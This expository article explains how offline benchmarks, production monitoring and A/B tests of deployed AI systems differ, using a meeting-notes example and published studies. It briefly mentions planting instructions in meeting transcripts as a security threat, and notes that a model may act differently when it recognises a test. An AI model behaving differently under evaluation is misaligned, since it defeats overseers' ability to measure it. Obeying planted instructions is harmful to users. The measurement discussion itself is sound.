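# Offline benchmarks and online monitoring of deployed AI systems, and what each can show

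## Offline tests, live monitoring and live experiments

Companies judge the quality of their AI products both before and after release. Before a release, developers collect offline evidence by running the system on a prepared set of cases and scoring its outputs. After the release, they collect online evidence from live use, such as ratings, complaints and error counts. Both kinds of evidence are often reported together as percentages, so readers can easily confuse them, but they support different conclusions because they are produced in different ways.

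For example, a team might maintain an assistant that turns a meeting transcript into a page of notes on what people discussed, what they decided and who promised to do what. Version A is in use. The team has built version B around a newer language model and wants to know whether B is better.

### Before release: a fixed set of cases

The team picks a fixed set of 100 transcripts of past meetings, runs both versions on all of them, and scores the notes by the same procedure. Users never see these notes. This is an offline evaluation, or benchmark, which scores a system on a fixed set of cases, under a fixed procedure, outside live use.

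A scorer compares an output with a reference answer, which can be a single answer or a list of facts. If the question is what a company earned in the third quarter, the reference answer is a figure, and a few lines of code can do the comparison. Meeting notes have no single correct wording, so their reference answer is a list of facts that the notes should contain. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) evaluates the summaries in Cisco's Webex software. Language models draft the lists of facts from the meeting transcripts, and people review some of the lists.

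Human graders could then compare the notes with the lists, but they are slow and expensive. Teams often use a model judge instead, which is a language model that scores another system's outputs. In the procedure of Zhong and colleagues, a model first splits the notes into separate claims, and the judge marks each claim as accurate or inaccurate. The judge also goes down the reference list and marks each fact as covered or not. Two scores follow:

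accuracy = accurate claims ÷ all claims in the notes

coverage = covered facts ÷ all facts on the reference list

If the notes make 20 claims, 17 of them accurate, and cover 20 of the 25 listed facts, they score 0.85 on accuracy and 0.80 on coverage. Because the judge compares the notes only with the list, not with the meeting itself, it can count a true remark as an error if the list omits it. The judge can also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, advises developers to check model judges closely against human experts and to let a judge return "Unknown" when it has too little information.

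Suppose B covers 80% of the listed facts and A covers 74% over the whole set. Both versions were tested on the same meetings and scored by the same judge, so the gap comes from the difference between the versions, plus some random variation, since a language model can write different notes each time it is given the same transcript.

### After release: watching users and assigning them

The team gives B to all users on 1 June, then tracks how many summaries get a thumbs-up, how often people rewrite the notes, and how many complaints arrive. This is online monitoring, which means collecting quality signals from live use without randomly assigning users to different versions. Most such signals are proxies, measured in place of the quantity of interest. The team cares whether the notes are correct and useful, and a thumbs-up is only loosely related to either.

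If users approved 70% of the summaries they rated in May and 76% in June, monitoring would show the rise but not its cause. Version B may have produced better summaries, but it is also possible that a large customer with short, orderly meetings joined in June, or that people who disliked the summaries stopped rating them.

To find the cause, the team would have had to keep A running alongside B and conduct a live experiment, or A/B test, which randomly assigns live users or requests to two versions and compares the outcomes. The new customer's employees and the disgruntled users would then each be split roughly equally between the two groups, so neither could explain a large difference in outcomes. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the usual procedure at companies such as Netflix and Spotify. The current version is called the "control" and the new one the "treatment",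 terms that come from clinical trials. Users do not know which version they have. A test typically runs for weeks, until the difference is statistically significant or the company decides not to wait any longer.

The word "online" covers two different activities, production monitoring and A/B testing. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, groups both under online evaluation, as is common. Anthropic lists them separately, with different strengths and weaknesses, which is safer because monitoring only observes what happens, while an experiment intervenes. Readers of a reported "online improvement" therefore need to check whether users were randomly assigned.

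The feedback path is the process that turns live signals into alerts, fixes or new benchmark cases. For example, a user complains that the notes left out a deadline. An engineer confirms the fault, removes the names from the transcript, writes the reference facts and adds the case to the test set, which now has 101 meetings. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production* (2025) recommends adding cases to the test set in this way whenever monitoring finds a new failure pattern.

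### One scorer, three uses

The meetings on 2 June have no reference answers, because nobody has listed the facts that their notes should contain. To make those lists, people or models would have to work through private conversations, which the team could afford for 100 transcripts but perhaps not for 100,000. According to hamel.dev, live data usually lack reference outputs, so teams rely on judges that can work without them.

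In its table of methods, Anthropic credits production monitoring with providing "ground truth on how agents actually perform" but also faults it because it "lacks ground truth for grading". Both points are right, because live data show what the system did and how users reacted, but seldom what the system should have done.

A judge without a reference list can still estimate accuracy by comparing each claim in the notes with the transcript, if privacy rules allow access to it. Coverage is harder to estimate, since the judge must first identify which facts mattered.

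For other products, a single judge can work unchanged before and after release. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge for LinkedIn's search. The judge follows a written policy to grade how well a result matches a query, from 0 to 4, and needs no reference answer for the individual query. To screen candidate models before release, engineers run queries from past traffic through them and have the judge grade the results. In A/B tests, the judge grades the results that real users in each group receive. Once a winning model has gone out to most members, the judge grades daily samples of live traffic for a dashboard. LinkedIn can therefore report the share of poor matches among the top ten results under the same name at all three stages.

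An evaluation can use real data and still be offline. Castells and Jannach distinguish online from offline evaluation by the order of events. In online evaluation, users receive the recommendations first and then give feedback, whereas in offline evaluation the test data already exist and users never receive what is being tested. LinkedIn's screening uses real people's queries, but it is offline because nobody sees the candidates' results. The three uses differ in which cases the judge scores, what stays fixed, and what the team compares.

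| | Cases | What stays fixed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | A set that the team chose before the run | The cases and the scoring procedure | Versions, on the same cases |
| Online monitoring | Whatever users bring, or a sample of it | At most the scoring procedure | One period with another, or with an alarm threshold |
| Live experiment | Live cases from the same weeks | The period and, up to chance, the mix of users | Versions, on groups that chance formed |

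At LinkedIn, even the sampling differs between screening and A/B tests. Le and colleagues deliberately over-represent rare queries, such as those in foreign languages, when they screen candidate systems. In A/B tests, they spread the sample across the main channels, such as email and the jobs page. If the poor-match rate is 10% before release and 8% after it, the system may have improved, or the second sample may just have had fewer hard queries.

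### What a quality claim has to specify

Readers cannot check the claim "The assistant's summaries are 85% accurate", or compare it with anything, until its author specifies five details.

1. Which version. A deployed system has many components, that is, parts that affect its output: the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer gives the model), a router that sends requests to one model or another, filters, the feedback path. A score for the model alone is no score for the product. Some components may be in live use although nobody reports a controlled measurement of them; these are deployed but unbenchmarked components.

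2. Which cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates two readings of a benchmark score, as NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 explains. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and its margin of error is larger because another draw of questions would have given another score. Two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. Neither covers live meetings that are unlike the test meetings. A difference between the cases on which a team tested a system and those it meets in use is a distribution shift.

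3. Which quantity. Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Even "success rate" is ambiguous: Anthropic points out that a system which succeeds in 75% of single attempts succeeds in all of three attempts only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The chance of at least one success in three, if the attempts are independent, is above 98%.

4. Compared with what. The comparison may be with the previous version, a rival product, a human note-taker, a threshold that the team set in advance, or nothing at all.

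5. Over what period. Live figures depend on the weeks they come from. Offline figures need a date too, because suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, as Commey warns. The scorer can change as well. At LinkedIn, Le and colleagues found that revisions to the grading policy could move the scores while the search system stayed the same, which looked like a fault in the system until they began to number the versions of the policy.

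With these details filled in, somebody else could check the claim. It would read something like, "On 100 transcripts from the spring, version B's notes covered 80% of the reference facts and version A's covered 74%, in runs from the last week of May with the same judge."

### Four kinds of claim

A claim can specify all five and still go further than its evidence, because claims also differ in kind.

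A descriptive claim states what a team observed, such as that users approved 76% of the summaries they rated in June. Claims about prevalence, the share of live cases in which a given behaviour or failure occurs, are descriptive. Measuring prevalence requires a representative sample of live use, so a benchmark that a team has filled with difficult meetings can't measure it directly, even if the scoring is accurate.

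A comparative claim puts two such figures side by side, for example that B covered more reference facts than A on the same 100 transcripts, or that approval was higher in June than in May. Both claims can be true without showing how B affected users.

Saying that replacing version A with version B raised approval among users makes a causal claim, and random assignment is worth the effort when testing it. An offline comparison also supports a causal claim, because only the version changed between the two runs, but that claim is limited to the effect on test scores.

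The fourth kind is predictive. The team concludes from B's lead on the benchmark that B will do better with users, and may be confident enough to skip the A/B test. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify argues that the usual ways of validating a benchmark do not justify this conclusion. They establish that the judge agrees with people about individual outputs, or that the benchmark ranks different models as people would. But offline tests score outputs, while live metrics measure what users do. In Schultzberg's example, a customer-support assistant, the judge decides whether a reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy, while the live outcome is whether the customer's problem goes away without a human agent or another request for help within seven days. The meeting assistant's offline and live results could diverge in the same way if B covers more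 facts by writing longer notes, which busy people then stop reading.

To predict a change's live effect from its offline gain, a team needs a record of past changes to the product in which the two tracked each other. With only one past launch, nobody can tell a stable relationship from a coincidence. The next change also has to resemble the earlier ones, so a record of small prompt edits may be a poor guide to a change of model.

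### Where the terms come from

Fixed test sets date back to at least the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon, at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, compared methods of indexing scientific papers. His second round of experiments produced a collection of 1,398 abstracts and 225 queries, with judgments of which abstracts were relevant to each query. The collection had the essentials of an offline benchmark, including reference answers, and researchers reused it for many years. Search engines later made it possible to observe how real users used a system, which is how Hofmann, Li and Radlinski define online evaluation in *Online Evaluation for Information Retrieval*. Developers of recommender systems, which choose the films or products to show a user, combined the two methods. As Castells and Jannach describe it, they use offline tests to produce a shortlist and run live experiments only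 on that shortlist, because live experiments take time and expose some users to worse versions.

Monitoring developed separately, in software operations, where engineers watched running programs for faults long before those programs contained language models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, traces its history from DevOps, a set of practices for testing and running software that was taking shape by 2008, to MLOps, the machine-learning version. The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not wider matters such as how fast AI spreads through the economy.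 The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers to derive six somewhat overlapping categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column apply these categories to the meeting assistant.

| NIST category | What it measures | For the meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether functions and features still work as intended | Share of notes that omit a decision |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Delay between the end of a meeting and the notes |
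| Human factors | How people and system interact, including quality and transparency | Ratings, and how often readers correct the notes |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts by a participant to plant instructions in the transcript |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Deletion of recordings on schedule |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Whether organisations come to rely on the notes as their only record |

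NIST's definition of "monitoring" is much broader than online monitoring in the sense above. It covers "any type of measurement" after release, including a live experiment or even a rerun of the old 100 transcripts on the version now in use. A company that truthfully says it monitors its deployed system may therefore be using offline tests, live monitoring or live experiments.

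## Why a paper may measure only the offline part of a deployed system

Zhong and colleagues at Cisco had both offline and live evidence about the meeting summaries in Webex, but they published firm conclusions only from the offline part, in which they benchmarked three language models on 114 meetings. Although live users' approval of the notes rose from about 69% to 81% over two months, the engineers drew no conclusion about the models from that rise.

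### The Webex benchmark

The 114 meetings consist of 34 city council meetings, 58 White House press briefings and 22 internal company meetings. Three OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.1, summarised each meeting from the same prompts. There are 340 summaries instead of 342 because two are missing for one council meeting. Two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored every summary, for a total of 680 judge runs, and the team averaged their scores. People reviewed the model-drafted reference lists only for the 22 company meetings.

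Besides accuracy and coverage, the team measured completeness, the average share of detail that a summary keeps from the facts it covers. If a committee approved an extension through June 2026, notes that mention the extension without the date cover the fact but lose points for completeness.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.583 | 0.814 | 0.804 |
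| gpt-5-mini | 0.574 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| gpt-5.1 | 0.553 | 0.886 | 0.942 |

Zhong and colleagues used a sign test to check whether these differences could be due to chance. For each pair of models, they counted the meetings on which each model scored higher, dropped the ties, and calculated how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven. On accuracy, gpt-4.1-mini beat gpt-5.1 on 69 meetings and lost on 43. On its own, that result has a p-value of 0.018, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the team made three such comparisons for each measure, and making more comparisons increases the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest of the three p-values by three, which raises it to 0.053. After correction, none of the accuracy differences is significant.

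The differences in completeness and coverage are far larger. gpt-5.1 beat gpt-4.1-mini on completeness in 109 meetings and lost in 3, and on coverage it won in 99 and lost in 3. All six comparisons on these two measures remain significant after correction, with p-values below one in ten billion.

The benchmark therefore shows that gpt-5.1 keeps more of what happened in a meeting, partly by writing more. Its summaries average about 40 claims, against 28 for gpt-4.1-mini, and they also contain more inaccurate claims, 18 against 12. The benchmark can't show which kind of summary Cisco's customers would prefer.

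The accuracy scores also depend heavily on the judge. For the same gpt-4.1-mini summaries, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 0.628 and GPT-5 gave 0.540. That gap is about three times the gap between the best and worst models. On the press briefings, no model scored above 0.47, although all three scored around 0.7 on the other meetings. Zhong and colleagues suspect the judges marked true details as errors because the reference lists for the briefings were too coarse. One briefing summary scored only 0.281, although neither judge found a claim in it that contradicted the reference.

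The team then rescored the summaries with DeepEval, an existing evaluation tool. They configured it to have a judge model give one overall accuracy rating instead of checking claims one by one. The press briefing scores rose above 0.9, and gpt-5.1 moved from last place to first. DeepEval used a different judge model, gpt-4.1-mini, which was also one of the three models being tested, so the comparison does not show which ranking is right.

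Even the offline part measures the product only indirectly. The judges scored 340 summaries that no customer received, because Zhong and colleagues generated them with a pipeline that mirrors the product's behaviour instead of taking them from production logs. Also, 92 of the 114 meetings are public proceedings, which may differ a good deal from the meetings that companies hold on Webex.

The benchmark is still useful for choosing between models, which is why the team built it. In a later run on the 56 council and company meetings, the team used the same judges and measures to compare gpt-4.1, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4. The newest, gpt-5.4, had the highest average on all three measures.

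### What the team saw in live use

The deployed system also has a feedback path, from which Zhong and colleagues report two sets of live figures.

The first set covers 30 days and contains 2,178 meetings after the team removed duplicates. Of these, 75.0% scored at least 4 for overall transcript quality, but only 23.1% did so for fluency. The team then used a fixed rule to select benchmark candidates: meetings with an overall score of 2 or less and a noise ratio of 30 or more. This produced 254 candidates, about 12% of the meetings. Adding them all would make the benchmark harder than everyday use.

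These scores describe the transcripts that the summarising model receives, whereas the benchmark evaluates the summaries that the model writes. A model can write a bad summary of a perfect transcript, so the 75.0% neither confirms nor contradicts the benchmark's accuracy scores.

The second set covers two months of user ratings. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from roughly 69% to 81% for notes and from roughly 78% to 82% for action items. Complaints about poor structure or missing details fell from the low 20s to single digits. These figures do concern the summaries, but they do not show why approval rose, because there was no random assignment.

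The feedback path in Zhong and colleagues' system is deployed but not benchmarked. They write that the "online evidence is not itself a benchmark", and they describe the path as context "while restricting the paper's measured claims to the offline loop". Their system diagram uses solid lines for the benchmarked part and dashed lines for the live part. They list what they have not reported about the live part, including how many of its alerts are correct, how many nominated cases enter the benchmark, how quickly and reliably it runs, and whether it affects releases.

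### What stops a team from finding out

Zhong and colleagues describe measuring the live part as a next step, and they cite confidentiality as their reason for withholding customers' meetings, but they do not explain why they ran no live experiment. Other teams have been more explicit about what prevented them from running one.

One obstacle to online measurement is the lack of a control group. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) describes this problem from inside Google. When a company gives everyone a new model at once, no users remain on the old one for comparison. Keeping some users on the old model would mean maintaining two systems and withholding the better one from paying customers. Many companies are unwilling to do that, or do it only for their most important changes.

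A company can also run an A/B test and still not learn what one change did. At the travel company Trip.com, AI agents proposed and tested changes to the model that ranks places to stay in search results. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) reports how much these changes improved the model on past data. The new version, V3.5, then went into the company's standard release process, where a single A/B test covers many changes. Wu and Hsieh therefore "make no online claim for V3.5 in isolation", which they call "an industry reality rather than an omission".

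Engineers at Alibaba faced both problems. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a language model that helps companies buy industrial parts. After the engineers added it to the search engine, the share of buying sessions that ended in a purchase rose by 7.11% relative to its earlier level. They present this only as an association because there was no control group. They later ran two A/B tests with about 100,000 users per group per day, but in the larger test the treatment group received new prompts, faster text generation and other changes along with the new model.

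The live experiment could not isolate the effect of the extra training on industrial texts, so the engineers compared two versions of the model offline, one with that training and one without. They gave both the same later fine-tuning. On 4,747 purchase requests, the version with the extra training produced exactly the right structured query 14.83% of the time, compared with 11.86% for the other.

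Versions and users also keep changing. Tribbia points out that a launch often coincides with advertising, press coverage and seasonal demand, any of which can increase use. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) gives a small-scale example. On 31 March 2026, its developers added Governor, a set of rules that intervene while an AI agent is working, to a live system, and they compared 101 recorded tasks from the four days before with 246 from the period after. They warn that the mix of tasks may have shifted, the user may have learned to work with the agent, and other parts of the system may have improved.

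Tribbia proposes comparing groups of users who should benefit differently from the same launch. If a new model improves much more at coding than at fiction, for example, programmers should benefit more than novelists. Comparing the two groups while both use the same version removes the effects of advertising and press coverage, provided these affect both groups equally. On data from 100,000 simulated users, the method recovered 81% to 88% of a built-in effect, and about all of it after a correction for measurement error. The method depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and simulated data cannot show whether this is true of real programmers and novelists.

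Some teams have no reference answers for live cases. *CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) studied a technical support assistant at Dell that people ask about particular support cases, repair orders and machines. The company had written 30 reference questions and answers. Such a set can cover the common kinds of question but not every customer's case, so the closest reference answer is usually about another customer's case, and its case number, date and status differ from those in the correct answer.

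They tested how a model judge uses such references. They took reference answers and changed the details to fit other cases, producing 50 answers that were correct by construction. An ordinary judge, which compared each answer with the original reference, rejected all 50. They then told the judge to treat the reference only as an example of the right procedure and to check the facts against the live case. With these instructions, the judge accepted all 50 and, in a separate set, caught all 50 planted contradictions. But it caught only 10 of 50 planted procedural errors, such as a missing step or the wrong policy.

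All these results come from constructed answers, for which the researchers knew the right verdict in advance. Chhabra and colleagues also published a plan to have experts grade 400 live interactions, but left the results for later work. It was reasonable to limit the measured claims to the constructed answers, because without expert grades the researchers could not have known which live answers were wrong.

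A judge can also work without reference answers. *From Text to Voice* (2026) compares judging with and without them for systems that turn a spoken request into a software command. The judges ranked three models in broadly the same order either way, but all three models scored higher without references. A team could use a judge without references to compare models on live data, but it should not compare those scores with scores from a benchmark that used references.

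### What stops a team from showing its results

Other obstacles mainly affect what a company can publish or what outsiders can check, and privacy affects both. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft's researchers analysed 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026 to study how office workers use the company's M365 Copilot assistant. They worked in an "eyes-off" environment, where nobody could read the raw conversations. Only totals and percentages covering at least five users from five customer organisations could leave it, and only after a privacy review. The researchers also had to exclude educational institutions and data under EU storage restrictions.

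This arrangement can show what people ask for, but it is much less suited to showing whether the answers were right. A model judge could grade the answers inside the environment, but nobody could check its grades by reading the conversations, which Anthropic advises developers to do.

Companies often keep part of a result confidential. Alibaba's engineers report that their new purchasing assistant raised the number of buyers' inquiries by 6.50% and the value of goods sold by 4.25%, both statistically significant. They withhold the totals as confidential, so a reader can't tell whether 6.50% means 65 extra inquiries or 65,000. The comparison may still be sound, because Alibaba knows the totals and assigned users at random. Confidentiality is therefore a better explanation for missing totals than for a missing online experiment.

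Outsiders also cannot repeat a live experiment on a system they do not control. For this reason, Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, expect that research on recommender systems will probably keep relying on offline tests, although they consider these an imperfect proxy for live performance. Public test data at least let other researchers find mistakes. Hidasi and Czapp found several, including ranking the right item against only 100 randomly chosen alternatives instead of the full catalogue. Under this method, an item that the system ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 has a better than 90% chance of appearing in the top 20.

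An offline study by a company can fall short of this standard too. Zhong and colleagues released the transcripts, reference lists and scores for the 92 public meetings, so readers can inspect individual verdicts. They withheld the 22 company meetings, as well as the prompts and internal code needed to rerun the benchmark. Outsiders can check much of the arithmetic but would have to rebuild parts of the system to repeat the test.

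None of these obstacles affects every team. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which develops conversational models designed to be engaging, ran an A/B test for every model update or promising change in training. It measured users over one week and reported the percentage change in two measures of engagement. Its team had an advantage over Cisco's because a company can measure engagement without knowing the right answers to users' questions. Cisco could have run an experiment on thumbs-ups, but that would not have measured whether the notes were accurate.

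### Does mentioning the deployment mislead readers?

A sceptic could argue that a company that has not measured its live system should leave it out of the paper. "Deployed at scale" sounds like an endorsement, so readers may trust an offline score more, even though a large company's use of the system is no evidence that the score predicts anything.

The Webex paper gives this worry some support. It reports that gpt-5.1 covers more facts, and then that approval of the notes rose by 12 points, so a reader may easily conclude that a better model pleased the users. Zhong and colleagues never claim this or link the rise to a change of model. Still, the ratings add little to their argument, and they are the figures a hurried reader is most likely to remember.

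Wu and Hsieh come closer to using live results to support an offline score. Their score measures how reliably the model ranks the things users click on or book above the things they ignore, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Work by people and AI agents together raised the score by 0.201 points, of which the agents contributed 0.083. To show that such small gains matter, Wu and Hsieh compare them with a threshold of 0.1 points, because past gains of about that size had led to roughly 0.1% more bookings. The comparison suggests how the new version would perform in live use, although they make no online claim for it. They don't describe the past experiments, so readers cannot judge how dependable the threshold is. They do acknowledge that the figures come from single training runs and that they make no deployment claim for the agents' share alone.

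A paper can also attribute live results to the wrong component. The introduction to *IndustryLLM* credits Alibaba's purchasing assistant with 4.25% more sales and 8.3% more satisfied inquiries. According to the detailed results, only the sales figure comes from the test of the assistant. The 8.3% comes from a separate two-week experiment on a step that standardises product descriptions before ranking.

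Leaving a description of the live system out of a paper would hide how the product works, and sometimes a serious fault. Chhabra and colleagues disclose that Dell's live monitoring had previously relied on the kind of judge that rejected all 50 correct answers. Without that disclosure, their benchmark would seem to test for an unlikely mistake. Readers who know about Cisco's feedback path can ask whether live complaints influenced the choice of test cases. They can also see that a benchmark of three models leaves most of the product untested.

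The reply is a convincing reason to describe the system, but a much weaker reason to print unexplained live numbers beside benchmark scores. Readers need to know that Cisco's feedback path exists and that nobody has reported how well it works, but they could learn both without the thumbs-up figures. A company that does print such figures should state the limits on what they mean next to them, as Zhong and colleagues do in the same paragraph.

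### Many product teams have the opposite gap

Cisco's team has a benchmark but no controlled live results. According to two recent surveys, many teams with live users have no benchmark.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are systems that use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, of which 14 had an agent in full production and six were running a pilot with real users. Fifteen teams had no benchmark, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and production monitoring. Of the five that had built a benchmark, one started from scratch with answers from experts, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets.

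Pan and colleagues found the teams by snowball sampling, starting with contacts at large technology companies and widening the search as they learned more, with the aim of varying industry and size. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and company policy limited who could talk. Even with a random sample of 20, a result of 75% would be compatible with a true share from about 53% to 89%. The researchers advise against treating their findings as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

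They also ran an online survey and advertised it at a Berkeley conference, an industry meetup and an online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. It drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot. All questions were optional, and only 31 respondents said how they evaluated their agents. Of these, 74% (about 23 people) used human checks and 52% used model judges, with some using both.

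The second survey covers younger companies. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) invited 50 AI product companies connected with a startup accelerator, and 27 replied between December 2025 and January 2026. They asked each company to choose the description that best matched its evaluation practice.

| Evaluation practice | Share of the 27 companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 25.9% | 7 |
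| A few model examples, checked by hand | 33.3% | 9 |
| Structured test set with automated scoring | 11.1% | 3 |
| A/B tests whose results feed back into development | 22.2% | 6 |

Each company could choose only one level, so some of the six with A/B tests may also have a test set. Even so, 16 of the 27 had at most a handful of examples that somebody checked by hand. Seventeen companies reported low confidence that a new version was better after an update, and two reported none. In 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

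This sample is no more representative than the first. All the companies had ties to one accelerator, nearly half of those invited did not answer, and most were in early commercial use or had not yet reached it. Lu and colleagues also used the survey to argue for the benchmark they introduced in the same paper, which gave them a reason to emphasise the gap.

The two surveys differ on what teams use instead of a benchmark. Pan and colleagues group A/B tests with user feedback and monitoring, so it is unclear from their 75% how many teams ran experiments. Among the startups, only six of 27 reported a working cycle of A/B tests. A team without a benchmark may therefore have good evidence from live use, or little more than complaints and its developers' impressions.

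The interviews suggest that some of the obstacles to measuring live systems also prevent teams from building benchmarks. Regulated fields have little public data, and two of the teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One of these teams, which builds an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers, may learn that an answer was wrong only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost. Another team adapts its voice agent to each client's software and local way of speaking, so a test set made for one client would not suit the next.

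## What a fixed benchmark can and cannot establish

A benchmark lets a team control what changes between two measurements, which monitoring rarely allows. If the transcripts and the judge stay fixed, a difference in scores between versions A and B of the meeting assistant can't come from easier meetings or a more lenient judge.

### Attributing a difference

If the team wants to know whether a new model is better, it also has to hold the prompts fixed, because a prompt alone can change a model's score substantially. Commey tested two small open models on 30 questions, which they had to answer from supplied documents with proper citations. When Commey appended some generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of cases that one model, Qwen 2.5, passed fell from 26 to 9. If Commey had switched models at the same time, nobody could have separated the two effects.

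When a benchmark fixes its prompts, its result holds only for those prompts. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their Webex benchmark does not compare the models using the best prompt for each.

The same goes for everything else that stays fixed, as an experiment with AI code reviewers illustrates. These tools read a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, and comment on problems in it. In *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested them offline on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. They built a simple reviewer and ran it with three combinations of models, changing nothing else. Each combination found 48 of the listed issues, although not the same 48. They then ran a second, even simpler reviewer on the same pull requests with four families of models, and the share of issues found varied by 15.4 percentage points. Changing the model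 therefore affected the number of issues found in only one of the two tools, though the experiments used different sets of models, which may account for part of the contrast.

### A paired comparison, step by step

Suppose these are the coverage scores, in per cent, for the first ten of the team's 100 transcripts.

| Meeting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
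| Version A | 88 | 61 | 75 | 92 | 54 | 80 | 68 | 85 | 71 | 66 | 74 |
| Version B | 92 | 70 | 83 | 96 | 66 | 72 | 77 | 85 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

Version A's scores range from 54 to 92, so some meetings are much harder to summarise than others. If the team had tested A on one set of ten meetings and B on another, the six-point gap could easily have come from one set being harder. Comparing the versions on each meeting removes that possibility.

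B wins eight meetings, A wins one, and meeting 8 is a tie. The sign test drops the tie and treats the other nine meetings as fair coin tosses. Nine tosses can come out in 2⁹ = 512 ways. B wins exactly eight in 9 of them and all nine in 1, for a total of 10. The team would have been just as interested in a lopsided result for A, so it doubles this total and gets a p-value of 20/512, or 0.039.

Now suppose the team also tested a version C and compared all three pairs, so that the p-values need the Holm correction. It multiplies the smallest by three, as in the Webex benchmark, the second smallest by two and the largest by one. (If an adjusted value comes out lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.)

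| Comparison | Wins | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 3 | 0.117 |
| C against A | 7 to 2 | 0.180 | 2 | 0.359 |
| C against B | 5 to 4 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |

After correction, ten meetings are too few to establish any difference. If B won at the same rate over all 100 transcripts, it would beat A 80 to 10, and the adjusted p-value would be below one in a trillion.

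The sign test counts wins and ignores their size, so B could pass even if it won most meetings by one point and lost a few by forty. The team should also report the average difference. The test also assumes that the cases are independent, but ten recordings of the same weekly meeting contain less information than ten unrelated meetings.

The calculation is simple, but few benchmark papers include anything like it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

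### Errors in the references and the judge

Even when models' scores differ significantly, the scores can be wrong. In the Webex benchmark, the two judges disagreed about which model was most accurate on city council meetings.

Reference lists can have gaps that no judge will notice. When experts reviewed the 50 pull requests again, each pass found real issues that earlier passes had missed. Zhang and colleagues also found 41 groups of similar comments in which at least three tools raised a concern missing from the list. When a tool reports a real but unlisted problem, the comment is counted as a false alarm, so the tool's precision, the share of its comments that are correct, looks too low. Its recall, the share of real issues that it finds, looks too high because the list is too short.

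An incomplete list of problems in a benchmark can penalise the most thorough tool, because the tool that finds the most unlisted problems loses the most points. The ranking would not change if the gaps in the list affected every tool equally.

### Cases that differ from live use

Benchmark developers often choose cases because they are easy to obtain. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of the benchmarks used only cases from readily available datasets, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

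Benchmark results also depend on the mix of easy and hard cases. Zhang and colleagues also scored code review tools on hundreds of thousands of live pull requests. A combined measure of precision and recall was almost 28 points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of at most 50 lines. A benchmark made up of small changes would therefore greatly overstate how well the tools would perform at a company with large ones. The drop was similar across tools, however, so the same benchmark could still help the company choose between them.

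Even a representative set of cases may not produce representative behaviour, since a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

### The tested version and the served version

Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model, but many people use the model only through a chat website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to the API and the chat interface within seconds of each other. They used a fresh browser session each time, turned off memory and, where they could, web search, and scored all the answers the same way.

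Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API than in the chat interface. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, and it was much larger on some benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chat interface. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API but 0.7 points lower in the chat interface.

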